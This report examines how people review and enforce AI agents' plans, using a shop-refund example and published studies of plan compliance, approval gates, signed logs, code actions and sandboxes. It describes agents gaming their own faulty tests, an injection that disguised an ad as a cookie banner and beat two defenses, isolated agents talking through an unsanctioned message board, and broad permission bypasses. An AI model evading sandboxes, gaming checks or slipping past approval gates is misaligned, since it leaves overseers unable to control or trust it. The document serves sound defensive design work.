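Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on bugs. They used four models and eight versions of the plan, mostly on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. SWE-agent includes the plan in the model's instructions but does not enforce it.

| Model | Usual departures from the standard plan | Compliance when the agent fixed the bug |
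| --- | --- | --- |
| Devstral-small | Adds phases, such as running the project's existing tests | Higher |
| GPT-5 mini | Adds phases, and often skips reproduction on easy bugs | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Adds almost nothing, but skips or reorders phases | Slightly higher, possibly by chance |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Skips and reorders phases more than the others | Higher |

The last column doesn't show that following the plan leads to success, because a run that breaks down early will miss the later phases and leave the bug unfixed. GPT-5 mini followed the plan most closely on hard bugs, which it was less likely to fix anyway.

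The runs with altered plans give better evidence. All four models fixed fewer bugs when the researchers removed the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, because they went through most of the same phases unprompted. It was larger for the DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely, so a plan may help an agent that doesn't keep to it.

An agent can score high because the plan matches its habits rather than because it is following the plan. Devstral-small wrote the reproduction test before editing the code even when told to do the reverse. It also kept writing such tests when the plan left them out. A reviewer who changes an agent's usual routine, for instance by moving a check earlier, should look at that step in the log afterwards.

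Agents did worse with a bad plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it relied on that phase to catch its own wrong patches. When the researchers added a final step to summarize the changes, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls on 413 problems, so even an edit that looks trivial to a reviewer can evidently disrupt some models.

Following a good plan could also hurt an agent's performance. Each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one, though only 4 to 16 of these remained after Liu and colleagues excluded bugs with inconsistent results. In those cases, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept changing its code to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They suspect that the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

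The simple remedy of repeating the plan every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance, left the other three models' compliance about the same, and improved success for all four. Liu and colleagues think a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages pile up after it.

On the harder SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average, though this result comes from only 31 problems, chosen because at least one of the models could solve them. The DeepSeek models in particular tended to alternate between reading and editing without ever reaching validation. If other agents do the same when a task gets difficult, they will miss the checks at the end of a plan when those checks are most needed.

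### When agents write their own plans

People wrote the plans in those experiments, but in plan review the agent usually writes them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had a model choose a type of plan and write it out, then gave the plan to an ordinary agent that picks one action at a time. A rule-based checker counted the plan's structure as kept if every step it could check took place in the declared order, even with extra actions in between.

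The tests cover simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified). Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest result among three models.

| Benchmark | Runs that kept the structure | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
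| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

Success should decline somewhat with plan length, because a single missed step counts as a failure. If an agent carried out each step as declared 80% of the time, it would complete a five-step plan as declared in 33% of runs and a ten-step plan in 11%. The decline on ALFWorld is steeper than this, though some of the groups contain few plans.

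The percentages are rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, Oota and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with two people's, using a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker scored 0.31 and 0.34 against the two people, who scored only 0.35 against each other. Whether a series of actions amounts to a step such as "look for the mug" is often debatable. A closed action vocabulary would remove much of this difficulty, because the plan and the log would use the same names for actions.

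The three models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, all open models of moderate size. Neither study tested the strongest models available in 2026, which may well keep to their plans better. But people give stronger agents longer tasks, so even if these agents depart from the plan less often per step, many runs could still include at least one departure.

### What enforcement gains and costs

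Oota and colleagues also built four executors, programs that control which part of the plan the model works on next. The table shows the share of tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed with each executor and with the unenforced plan.

| How the agent ran | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan given as advice | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| Fixed plan, no changes | 56% | 37% | 37% |
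| Plan revised after each step | 63% | 40% | 39% |
| Plan split into subgoals | 84% | 44% | 54% |
| Several plans tried, best one kept | 92% | 40% | 58% |

Part of the jump from 48% to 92% comes from having several attempts. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues ran an agent without a plan three times and let the same judge pick the best run. Trying several plans still did better, by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld across the three models. The shop couldn't pick the best of three runs, because it can issue October's refunds only once.

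The fixed plan, which most closely resembles plan review, gained eight points on ALFWorld and one on SWE-bench but lost ten on WebArena, where websites often contain something the plan didn't cover. CaMeL similarly had losses from committing to a program in advance. Splitting the plan into subgoals did better on all three benchmarks, so it may be sensible to fix the subgoals and the limits and let the agent choose some of the smaller steps.

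An executor that enforces the order of steps doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the plan. With a fixed plan on ALFWorld, the three models completed 86% to 93% of the steps on average before they ran out of permitted moves, and reached the end of the plan in 54% to 73% of tasks. The shop's agent could likewise issue the refunds but stop before sending the emails. The executor should therefore report which approved steps the agent didn't complete.

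### Whether a departure is a fault

Liu and colleagues argue that developers should use compliance as a warning signal rather than try to maximise it. Plans are guesses about conditions that nobody has checked yet, so an agent that always obeys its plan will write a useless test because the plan calls for one, or send Ana's refund to a closed card and then email her that it has arrived.

But if the agent can change the plan freely, approval means very little. The employee approved Ben's refund for a particular amount, card and reason. If the agent changes one of these because it thinks it has a better idea, the shop's records will still show an approved refund, and the employee will appear responsible for a decision they never made. The agent may also be wrong that its idea is better.

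Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different changes. Perseverance's drivers approve limits along with the route, so they have already approved any detour within those limits. The shop similarly needs to distinguish changes that the original approval covers from changes that require a new decision from the reviewer.

### When a change needs fresh approval

Suppose staff have approved the plan for Ana and Ben, and the agent has begun work.

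| Change | Fresh approval? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent repays Ben before Ana | No | The methods allow either order |
| The search times out, so the agent repeats it | No | It only reads records |
| Ana's card is closed, so the agent drops her refund and her email and reports this | No | No money moves, and staff can follow it up |
| The agent wants to pay Ana by another card | Yes | The money would go somewhere new |
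| Ben's refund changes from £80 to £60 | Yes | Staff agreed to a different amount |
| The agent finds that Cara also paid twice | Yes, for Cara | Nobody has considered her case |
| The agent wants to skip the question about Ben | Yes | Staff were relying on that check |
| Ben's bank repays him before the refund goes out | Yes | The reason for the refund has gone |

Under a workable rule based on these cases, the agent must go back to the reviewer before it adds an action that affects someone outside the shop, changes the recipient or content of such an action, or removes or postpones a check. It must also go back if a fact the reviewer relied on is no longer true. It can make other changes itself, as long as the log records them.

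In the case of Ben's bank, comparing the trajectory with the plan would not reveal the problem, because the plan hasn't changed. The software can catch it only if the plan lists the facts it depends on, such as "no dispute is open for charge 131", and something rechecks them just before the payment. To recheck that fact, the shop would have to add an action that looks up disputes.

If Cara's refund is the only addition, staff need to review only that refund and check that the total is still within the limit. The rule should also stay fairly simple. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* points out that the system blocks safe actions when designers sort actions too coarsely, and that sorting them too finely is hard to maintain.

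### An executor that accepts only approved steps

The agent shouldn't apply this rule itself, because an agent that has drifted from the plan may not recognise that it has. Ordinary software between the agent and the payment system can apply it instead. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a gate of this kind, which converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that two differently worded requests for the same refund look identical, and then decides whether to authorise the action. No action takes effect without that authorisation, regardless of the model's reasoning.

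For the shop, the gate would store the approved plan and compare each request with it. "Issue refund, charge 131, £80, to Ben" passes if it is in the plan and staff have answered the question about Ben. A request to refund charge 130 as well doesn't match anything in the plan, so the gate holds it for a person to review.

Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *RunAgent*, which executes plans written in ordinary English. It recognises a few keywords, including IF for conditions and FORALL for repetition, and checks each step's output before starting the next. They added FORALL because language models told to do something for every item in a list often do it for only some of them, which would be a serious fault with 31 customers to repay.

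Two features of RunAgent would be unsafe for refunds. First, it uses a language model to decide whether an IF condition holds, although ordinary software can check whether £80 is more than £50. Second, if a step keeps failing its checks, the system accepts a plain answer from the model so that the plan can continue. This may be reasonable for the reasoning and science problems on which Srivastava and colleagues tested RunAgent, but an executor that handles money should stop instead.

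### Approval for one exact action

An approval can also fail because it covers an earlier version of the action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how a request becomes a goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, then an operation with a specific amount and recipient. Any of these stages can introduce a change. If staff approve "refund Ben's duplicate" before the agent fills in the charge and the card, they haven't approved where the money goes.

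*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes turning each approval into a signed right that the agent can use once. Its system, EffectMatch, shows the reviewer the exact content of the action and signs that same content. The right is tied to several conditions, including the current state of the task, the version of the plan and an expiry time. It becomes invalid if the target, the amount or relevant circumstances change. For example, if someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer works.

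The approval for Ben might read: charge 131, £80, original card, plan version 2, no open dispute, valid until 6 p.m., one use. If the payment company's reply gets lost and the agent tries again, then in EffectMatch the same approval can't authorise another £80.

This precision suits a short list better than a rule. If staff approve "refund one charge in each confirmed pair" before the search, there are no charge numbers to sign yet. The shop would have to bind the approval to the rule and its limits, and then trust the matching step. This is another reason to ask for approval after matching.

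### An intention recorded before each action

Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes that an agent should state what it is about to do, and why, before every action. The document is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It dates from May 2026, expired in November and is not a standard. The procedure is as follows:

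1. The agent requests an action and attaches a declaration. This includes the action's name, the goal, the kind of reasoning behind it, the agent's confidence from 0 to 1, and whether it wants a person to decide.
2. A separate enforcement component checks that the declaration is complete and writes it to the log.
3. The component applies the organisation's policy and allows or refuses the action. If the agent has declared that it needs a person's judgement, the action waits even if the policy would allow it.
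4. The component logs the result and compares the action that took place with the one declared. A mismatch counts as a critical finding and goes to a person.

A refusal comes with a list of alternatives so that the agent doesn't try the same thing again. If it retries, it has to explain what has changed. One of Sato's sample policies blocks an action after three refusals.

Because the agent writes the declaration first, it can't invent a reason after something has gone wrong. The reason may still be false, and the research on written reasoning found that models' stated reasons are often incomplete. The enforcement component doesn't verify the confidence figure either.

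The comparison at the end covers only the action's name, so it would miss an agent that declares "issue refund" and then pays the wrong customer. Sato also requires the declaration to name the same action that the agent submits for the policy check, so a mismatch would more likely reveal a fault in the enforcing software than a decision by the agent to do something else. And an agent can depart far from the approved plan while each action matches the declaration made just before it. The declaration would be more useful for plan review if it also had to name the approved step that the action carries out.

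### Logs that show tampering

Chained logs reveal alterations because each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes Ben's refund in the log from £800 to £80, the code for that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the code in every later entry. A digital signature prevents them from doing this unless they have the signing key.

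The agent must therefore have no access to the key. Sato's draft allows three arrangements: the application manages the key itself, a separate process holds it out of the agent's reach, or special hardware protects it. Only the last two would keep the key from an agent that can read the application's files.

Aegis, the gate described by Nian and colleagues, chains and signs its entries. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. The gate would add about half a second in total to October's 31 refunds and 31 emails.

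False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but this small sample provides little evidence of how well it would stop attacks designed to get past it.

A signed log shows only that the entries haven't changed, and an entry may have been wrong from the start. The log should therefore record the request for a refund and the payment company's confirmation as separate events.

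### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will require some logging and oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The shop's refund agent would probably not be one of them.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. Sato presents the declarations as a way to satisfy this article, but the article's general duty is to record relevant events, and it doesn't mention an agent's reasons for acting.

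The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve a plan in advance, but two people must confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

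Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment published that July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

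## Where fixed action sets fail

An executor that accepts only approved actions can finish a task only if the vocabulary contains the actions the task needs. Suppose a shop has promised a customer, Dana, £10 of store credit because her parcel arrived late. None of the shop's six actions adds credit to an account.

Coverage is the share of tasks that the vocabulary can express. If the shop receives 40 complaints in November and the six actions are enough for 34 of them, coverage is 85%. The designer shouldn't count a complaint as covered if the agent's whole plan is to ask a person to deal with it, since that plan fits every complaint.

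### What agents do without the right action

An agent that lacks the action it needs can do one of three things:

- stop: it asks a member of staff to add Dana's credit
- misuse the nearest action: it uses "notify customer" to tell Dana about £10 that she hasn't received
- fall back on a general action: if it also has "run shell", it writes a command that changes Dana's balance in the shop's database

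Stopping is the safest option and takes up only staff time, but agents often fail to recognise that they can't do a task. The language models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised only about 9% of impossible tasks.

Using the nearest available action is sometimes reasonable. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chooses among a kitchen robot's skills. The skills include moving objects, opening drawers and driving around the kitchen, but apparently not wiping. When someone reports a spill and asks for help, the robot finds a sponge, brings it to them and stops. This is useful, and anyone who reads the plan can see that the person who asked for help will have to do the wiping.

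In other cases the nearest available action is useless. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *DynaSaur*, gave an agent a map in a spreadsheet and asked for the colour of the cell it would reach after 11 moves. The agent's file reader returned the text in the cells but not their colours. The agent had no other way to read the file, so it kept calling the same tool until it ran out of steps. Each call was valid, so checking the log against a list of permitted actions would have found nothing wrong.

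Preconditions prevent some kinds of misuse. The shop's agent can't repay Dana through "issue refund", because that action requires a confirmed duplicate. The designer should add a similar condition to "notify customer", so that the agent can announce a refund only after the payment company confirms it.

A general action improves coverage immediately, but it is usually opaque. Since 2022, developers have nevertheless moved steadily towards general actions.

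### From a list of skills to programs

SayCan had a closed vocabulary of 551 skills, such as "pick up the apple". At each step, the system gave every skill a score:

score = p(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × p(the skill will succeed, given the current state)

The language model estimated the first probability from the skill's description, and a model trained on the robot's attempts estimated the second. The robot carried out the highest-scoring skill, and the system then scored the list again, until "done" scored highest. The language model couldn't invent an action, since it only scored the listed ones. But one of them always scored highest, even if none suited the request.

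In a mock kitchen, human raters judged that SayCan chose suitable skills for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74% successfully. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Ahn and colleagues wrote the instructions to test the system, so these results don't show how much of what people want from a kitchen robot SayCan could do. The researchers named the range and quality of the robot's skills as the main bottleneck.

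The robot system SayCan can be given new skills without retraining its language model. After skills for using a drawer were added, it planned all 21 new requests correctly and did no worse on the old ones. But the robot completed only 33% of the new requests, because it often failed when it had to perform several of these skills in a row. A designer who adds an action therefore has to test both whether it appears in the right plans and how well the agent performs it.

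*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which agents write short Python programs instead of making separate tool calls. An agent that would otherwise make 20 calls to look up 20 charges can write one loop. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with code and 53.7% with calls written as text. With code, it also needed fewer turns, 5.5 on average instead of 7.7. Code worked best for 12 of the 17 models.

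The agents had the same task-specific tools in every format, so much of this gain probably came from combining tools more easily. Programs can combine tools while keeping to a closed vocabulary. The shop's six-line refund program, for example, has a loop and a condition but calls only the shop's own actions. CodeAct's agents could also write any other Python and use existing software packages, for instance to download data and train a statistical model on it. This greatly increases coverage, but a reviewer has to read each program to know what kind of action it is.

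DynaSaur lets the agent add to its own set of actions. When no existing action is suitable, the agent writes a new Python function, runs it and saves it for later tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and reading various kinds of file.

| What the agent could use | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Human-designed tools only | 35.2% |
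| Human-designed tools and functions it wrote during the task | 38.8% |
| Human-designed tools, new functions and saved functions | 41.8% |
| New and saved functions, but no human-designed tools | 23.0% |

The human-designed tools made the biggest difference, which suggests that designing the set of actions carefully is worthwhile. But missing tools also caused failures. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 22 questions that the agent answered correctly only when it could write functions. In 12 of these, the agent with the fixed set lacked a necessary tool, and in one, a tool didn't return the information the agent needed.

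They also measured coverage by step rather than by task. For each successful run, they calculated

coverage = 1 − (steps that needed a new function ÷ all steps)

Average coverage was 0.07 when the agent's only action was submitting an answer. Adding the human-designed tools raised coverage sharply, and it then rose slowly as the agent saved more functions. It was still well below half with 68 actions, partly because the agent tended to write functions that were too specific to reuse.

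That habit is also bad for reviewers, who would have to learn a new function for almost every task and would seldom see it again. The agent also writes each function's one-line description, so a reviewer who reads only the description is relying on the agent's account of its own code.

### Screen control and scripts that call tools

An agent that can click and type has even broader coverage, because it can use almost any program that a person can, including programs that offer no tools for agents. But the reviewer no longer sees named operations, and can't tell what a click does without seeing the screen.

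Software can restore some of the names by listing the actions available at each moment, such as the buttons on the current web page. *Dyad* (2026) builds this into the language model, which scores the available actions directly instead of writing its choice as text. The paper responds to earlier models that had learned a fixed set of actions and couldn't handle new ones on unfamiliar web pages. The agent always picks from a list, but the list changes with every page, so nobody can read the whole vocabulary before the run.

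By late 2025, long lists of tools had become expensive, which gave developers another reason to let models write code. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* explains that an agent with thousands of tools may have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read, before it reaches the user's request. The results that tools return use more tokens. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one program to another, the text passes through the model twice, which can take an extra 50,000 tokens.

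Anthropic's solution is to present the tools as code files. The agent opens only the files it needs and writes a script that calls those tools. In one example, this cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The transcript can also go from one program to the other without the model reading it, which helps when the data is private.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the documentation for a later version of this idea, reports mixed gains:

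- On two web-research benchmarks, performance rose by an average of 11% and the models read 24% fewer input tokens.
- On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, accuracy stayed the same and billed input tokens fell by about 38%.
- On customer-service tasks that needed only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

The shop's work on a single complaint is most like the customer-service tasks, so the shop would lose little by keeping a closed list of named actions for it. The shop would have more reason to use a script to check thousands of charges.

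When an agent acts by writing code, the reviewer has to approve a whole script instead of a single call. *How Code Mode works*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a set-up in which the model sees one tool, "codemode", with one field for the code. This action set is as small as possible, but a reviewer can't tell from the tool's name what the agent will do.

### How users widen an agent's permissions

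Users often choose general actions too. In Claude Code, they can write a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which are nearly equivalent. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they refer only to rule-writers, about half of them did, or roughly 24% of all active users.

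An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. If a rule allows any command beginning with "python", the agent can use Python to run code that deletes files, sends data or starts further shell commands, even though the rule names only one program. A set of 50 carefully defined actions therefore no longer effectively limits what the agent can do once a Python interpreter is added to it.

Broad permission rules are convenient because a coding agent has to run the code it writes. Users also turned off checks more generally. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands skip its classifier.

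A team that limits its agent to a fixed set of actions should therefore expect pressure to expand the set. If the agent stops for every request like Dana's, someone will eventually add a "run shell" action to save time.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

If agents act by writing programs, reviewers would like software to check those programs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, limits what such software can do. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks. For any such property, no checker can decide correctly, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has it.

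The refund task can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose someone has a perfect checker for the property "never issues a refund over £50".

1. Take any program P and disconnect it from the refund system.
2. Write a new program Q that runs P and then, if P finishes, refunds £500.
3. Q breaks the £50 rule if P finishes, and obeys it if P runs forever.
4. By checking Q, the checker would reveal whether P ever finishes.

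Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist. Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs compute, but the same argument applies to the actions they take. The argument also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state it could reach, but there are far too many to check in practice.

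The theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct answer for every program. Reviewers can still use a checker that rejects any program it can't verify. The compiler that Odersky and colleagues used works this way, refusing every program that might leak secret data, including some that are harmless.

Many individual programs are also easy to check. In the shop's six-line program, the only call to "issue refund" comes after a condition on the amount, so anyone can see that a refund over £50 requires a "yes" from staff. Designers can make more programs easy to check by restricting the language, for instance by allowing loops over finite lists but not loops that might run forever. The most restricted language allows only a flat list of primitive actions, which software can check in a single pass.

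Controlling a program's effects does not require predicting its behaviour. A gate in front of the payment system can block the £500 refund when Q requests it, even if nobody knew beforehand that P would finish.

Rice's theorem doesn't explain why reviewers miss faults. Most of the defects that people missed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were in short Python programs, and a suitable test would have revealed them.

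### When each step depends on the last result

Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why its payment system charged customers twice. The agent might start with the payment logs. If the duplicates all come from the mobile app, it should check recent changes to the app. If they all occurred within one hour, it should check what the server was doing then. An honest plan would be "read the logs, form a hypothesis, test it, repeat as necessary and write a report".

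A reviewer could approve this plan but would learn very little from it, because the agent hasn't yet made the important choices. Agents are useful for such work because they don't need step-by-step instructions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance. They conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it works, which brings back the problem of tired reviewers.

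A fixed action set also suits research poorly. To test one hypothesis, the agent may need to repeat a payment on a copy of the system with a slow network connection. No designer would have listed that action, and a list of every experiment the agent might need would be endless. If the designer instead adds a general "run experiment" action, its meaning depends entirely on the code inside it.

Much of the investigation only involves reading records, so reviewers could still approve which records the agent may read, how long it may work and what it may change. But these limits don't prevent a wrong conclusion. For example, the agent might leave out incomplete records and miss the payments in which the fault occurred, and the shop might then spend a week repairing the wrong program.

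### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

One response to these difficulties is a conditional plan, with a branch for each situation the agent might meet. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tests how well such plans work for computer use, where agents normally look at the screen before every action.

In its design, called NOVA, a planning model writes a complete program from the user's request without ever seeing the screen. Each part of the program has three stages:

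1. Observe: a second model looks at the screen and describes it.
2. Verify: a language model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and answers true or false.
3. Act: ordinary software follows the branch for that answer, which may click a button that the second model has located.

The researchers used OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. The table shows results for three models that operated the screen. Each model appears to have been tested on the tasks it had already solved when working in the ordinary way, with up to 15 steps.

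| Model operating the screen | Tasks | Solved on the first attempt | Solved in at least one of five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

It's impressive that a planner can do this without seeing the screen, but the first-attempt figures are the relevant ones for most real work. The five-attempt figures matter only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded and the failed attempts did no harm.

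The researchers also report that NOVA raised the overall success rate of UI-TARS from 24.4% to 29.0%, though the higher figure allows three attempts. Both figures include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. UI-TARS with NOVA solved 15.0% of the 339 automatically scored tasks on the first attempt. All the models date from 2025, and results depended mainly on planner quality, so newer planners would probably do better.

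The plans are a bigger problem for reviewers. NOVA's plans averaged 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where the agent uses named tools instead of a screen, averaged 52 lines, five calls and four branches. About half of a typical screen plan is fallbacks that the agent won't use in a given run, but the reviewer can't know which half will go unused. Repeated plans for the same task also had very little in common, so a reviewer couldn't save time by remembering the last one.

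A shorter plan can be less reliable. Removing NOVA's instructions about observing and verifying left the plans with only 11 branches and reduced first-attempt success with UI-TARS from 41.7% to 6.7%. The extra branches make the plan harder to read, but they are largely responsible for its success.

Conditional plans also have a security weakness. An attacker can't add a new action to a NOVA plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. The researchers demonstrated this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. The plan contained a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. A reviewer who had approved every branch would have approved that click. The researchers tried two defenses, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but versions of the attack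 got past both.

### Short plans, renewed often

If nobody can plan a whole investigation, the agent can plan a small part, report what it found and then propose the next. For the double charges, the first plan might be to read October's payment logs and group the duplicates by device and hour. Staff would see the result before deciding whether the agent should examine the mobile app.

This suits research much better than a conditional plan, since nobody has to imagine results that may never occur. It also lets staff contribute what they know, for example that the shop changed payment companies on 12 October.

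But short plans require more reviews. If the investigation takes 60 steps and each plan covers five, staff have to review 12 plans. If each plan covers only one step, staff are back to approving every step, as with permission prompts. The reviewer also never sees the whole plan, so limits on spending or data access must carry over from one short plan to the next.

Frequent planning can also take a lot of compute. NOVA tested a version in which the planner gave one instruction at a time, still without seeing the screen. This version solved 33.3% of the 60 UI-TARS tasks on the first attempt and 66.7% within five attempts, about as many as full plans solved within five. It used about 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, while a plan written once used less than twice as many.

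### Reviewed additions to the vocabulary

An agent could also propose new actions but use them only after someone has approved them. mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a short comment on Anthropic's article, suggests this for tools that language models write. Once a tool has passed review, agents could use it freely within set boundaries.

For Dana's complaint, the agent could draft an action called "add store credit" that takes a customer and an amount as parameters. A member of staff would check its preconditions and effects, set a maximum of £20 and perhaps ask a programmer to test it. After that one careful review, the agent could handle every similar complaint without stopping for another.

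Review is harder to justify when the agent needs an action only once. DynaSaur's agent seldom reused its functions, even though Nguyen and colleagues had told it to write general ones. In research, the reviewer could spend longer checking an experiment's code than the agent spends running it. The shop would also need to store the exact version it approved, because a function's effects can change if someone later edits it or a tool it calls.

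Checking a new function takes programming skill. The shop's staff understand store credit but may not be able to tell whether 40 lines of Python add it correctly. They could at least judge tests written in ordinary language, such as "Dana has £0, we add £10, and she now has £10".

### Free work inside a sandbox

A designer can also let the agent write any code inside a sandbox but allow it to affect anything outside only through a closed set of actions. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling works roughly this way. Claude's script runs in an isolated container, and when it calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses while the developer's own software handles the request.

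For the double charges, the shop could put a copy of its payment records in the sandbox and let the agent analyse them freely. Staff would know without reading the scripts that none of them could issue a refund or email a customer, and the reviewer would still have a short list of actions that matter. Of the designs here, this one seems the most promising for research because nobody has to predict the analysis.

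Sandboxing works only if the sandbox isolates the agent. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Anthropic also warns that running code from agents needs secure isolation, limits on computing resources and monitoring, requirements that direct tool calls avoid.

Even a perfect sandbox doesn't make the agent's results correct. If a script in the sandbox pairs the wrong charges, the agent will request a refund that looks normal. Reading can also have outside effects. A web search sends the search terms to another company, and those terms could include Ana's address. The closed set therefore has to cover requests for information as well as payments and messages.

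The separation is least helpful when the agent's work produces a program. Suppose the agent finds the fault in the payment system and writes a repair. The only outside action is "submit repair", but its argument is code that will run on every future payment. The action is opaque again, and someone has to review the code before the shop uses it.

### Approving tool calls made from within code

The last design also lets the agent write a script, but a person must approve particular calls as the script reaches them. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes this for Code Mode. The developer marks the calls that need approval, such as payments and deletions, and the system holds each one until a person accepts or rejects it or a time limit expires. The waiting request identifies the service and the operation, so the reviewer sees "issue refund" even though the model's only tool is "codemode".

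This gives the reviewer the exact action, including its final amount and recipient, which is more precise than a plan written before the search. But the request alone doesn't show how the script chose Ben's charge 131. If the script reaches "issue refund" inside a loop, staff may also have to answer 31 separate requests for October.

Human reviewers can be too slow for running code. In Anthropic's system, a script stops waiting for a tool after about four minutes, and Claude then typically tries the call again. If an employee approves Ben's £80 refund after six minutes and then approves the repeated request, Ben could be paid twice, unless the payment system recognises the repeat or the shop has tied its approval to a single refund. Cloudflare has a separate feature that can hold a task for months while it waits for a decision, but the facts behind the request may have changed by then.

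The shop can avoid most of these problems by having the script submit all 31 refunds as one batch for approval. The employee still wouldn't know whether the matching code was right, but they could check a few of the proposed refunds against the shop's order records. They would probably learn more from this than from reading the script.
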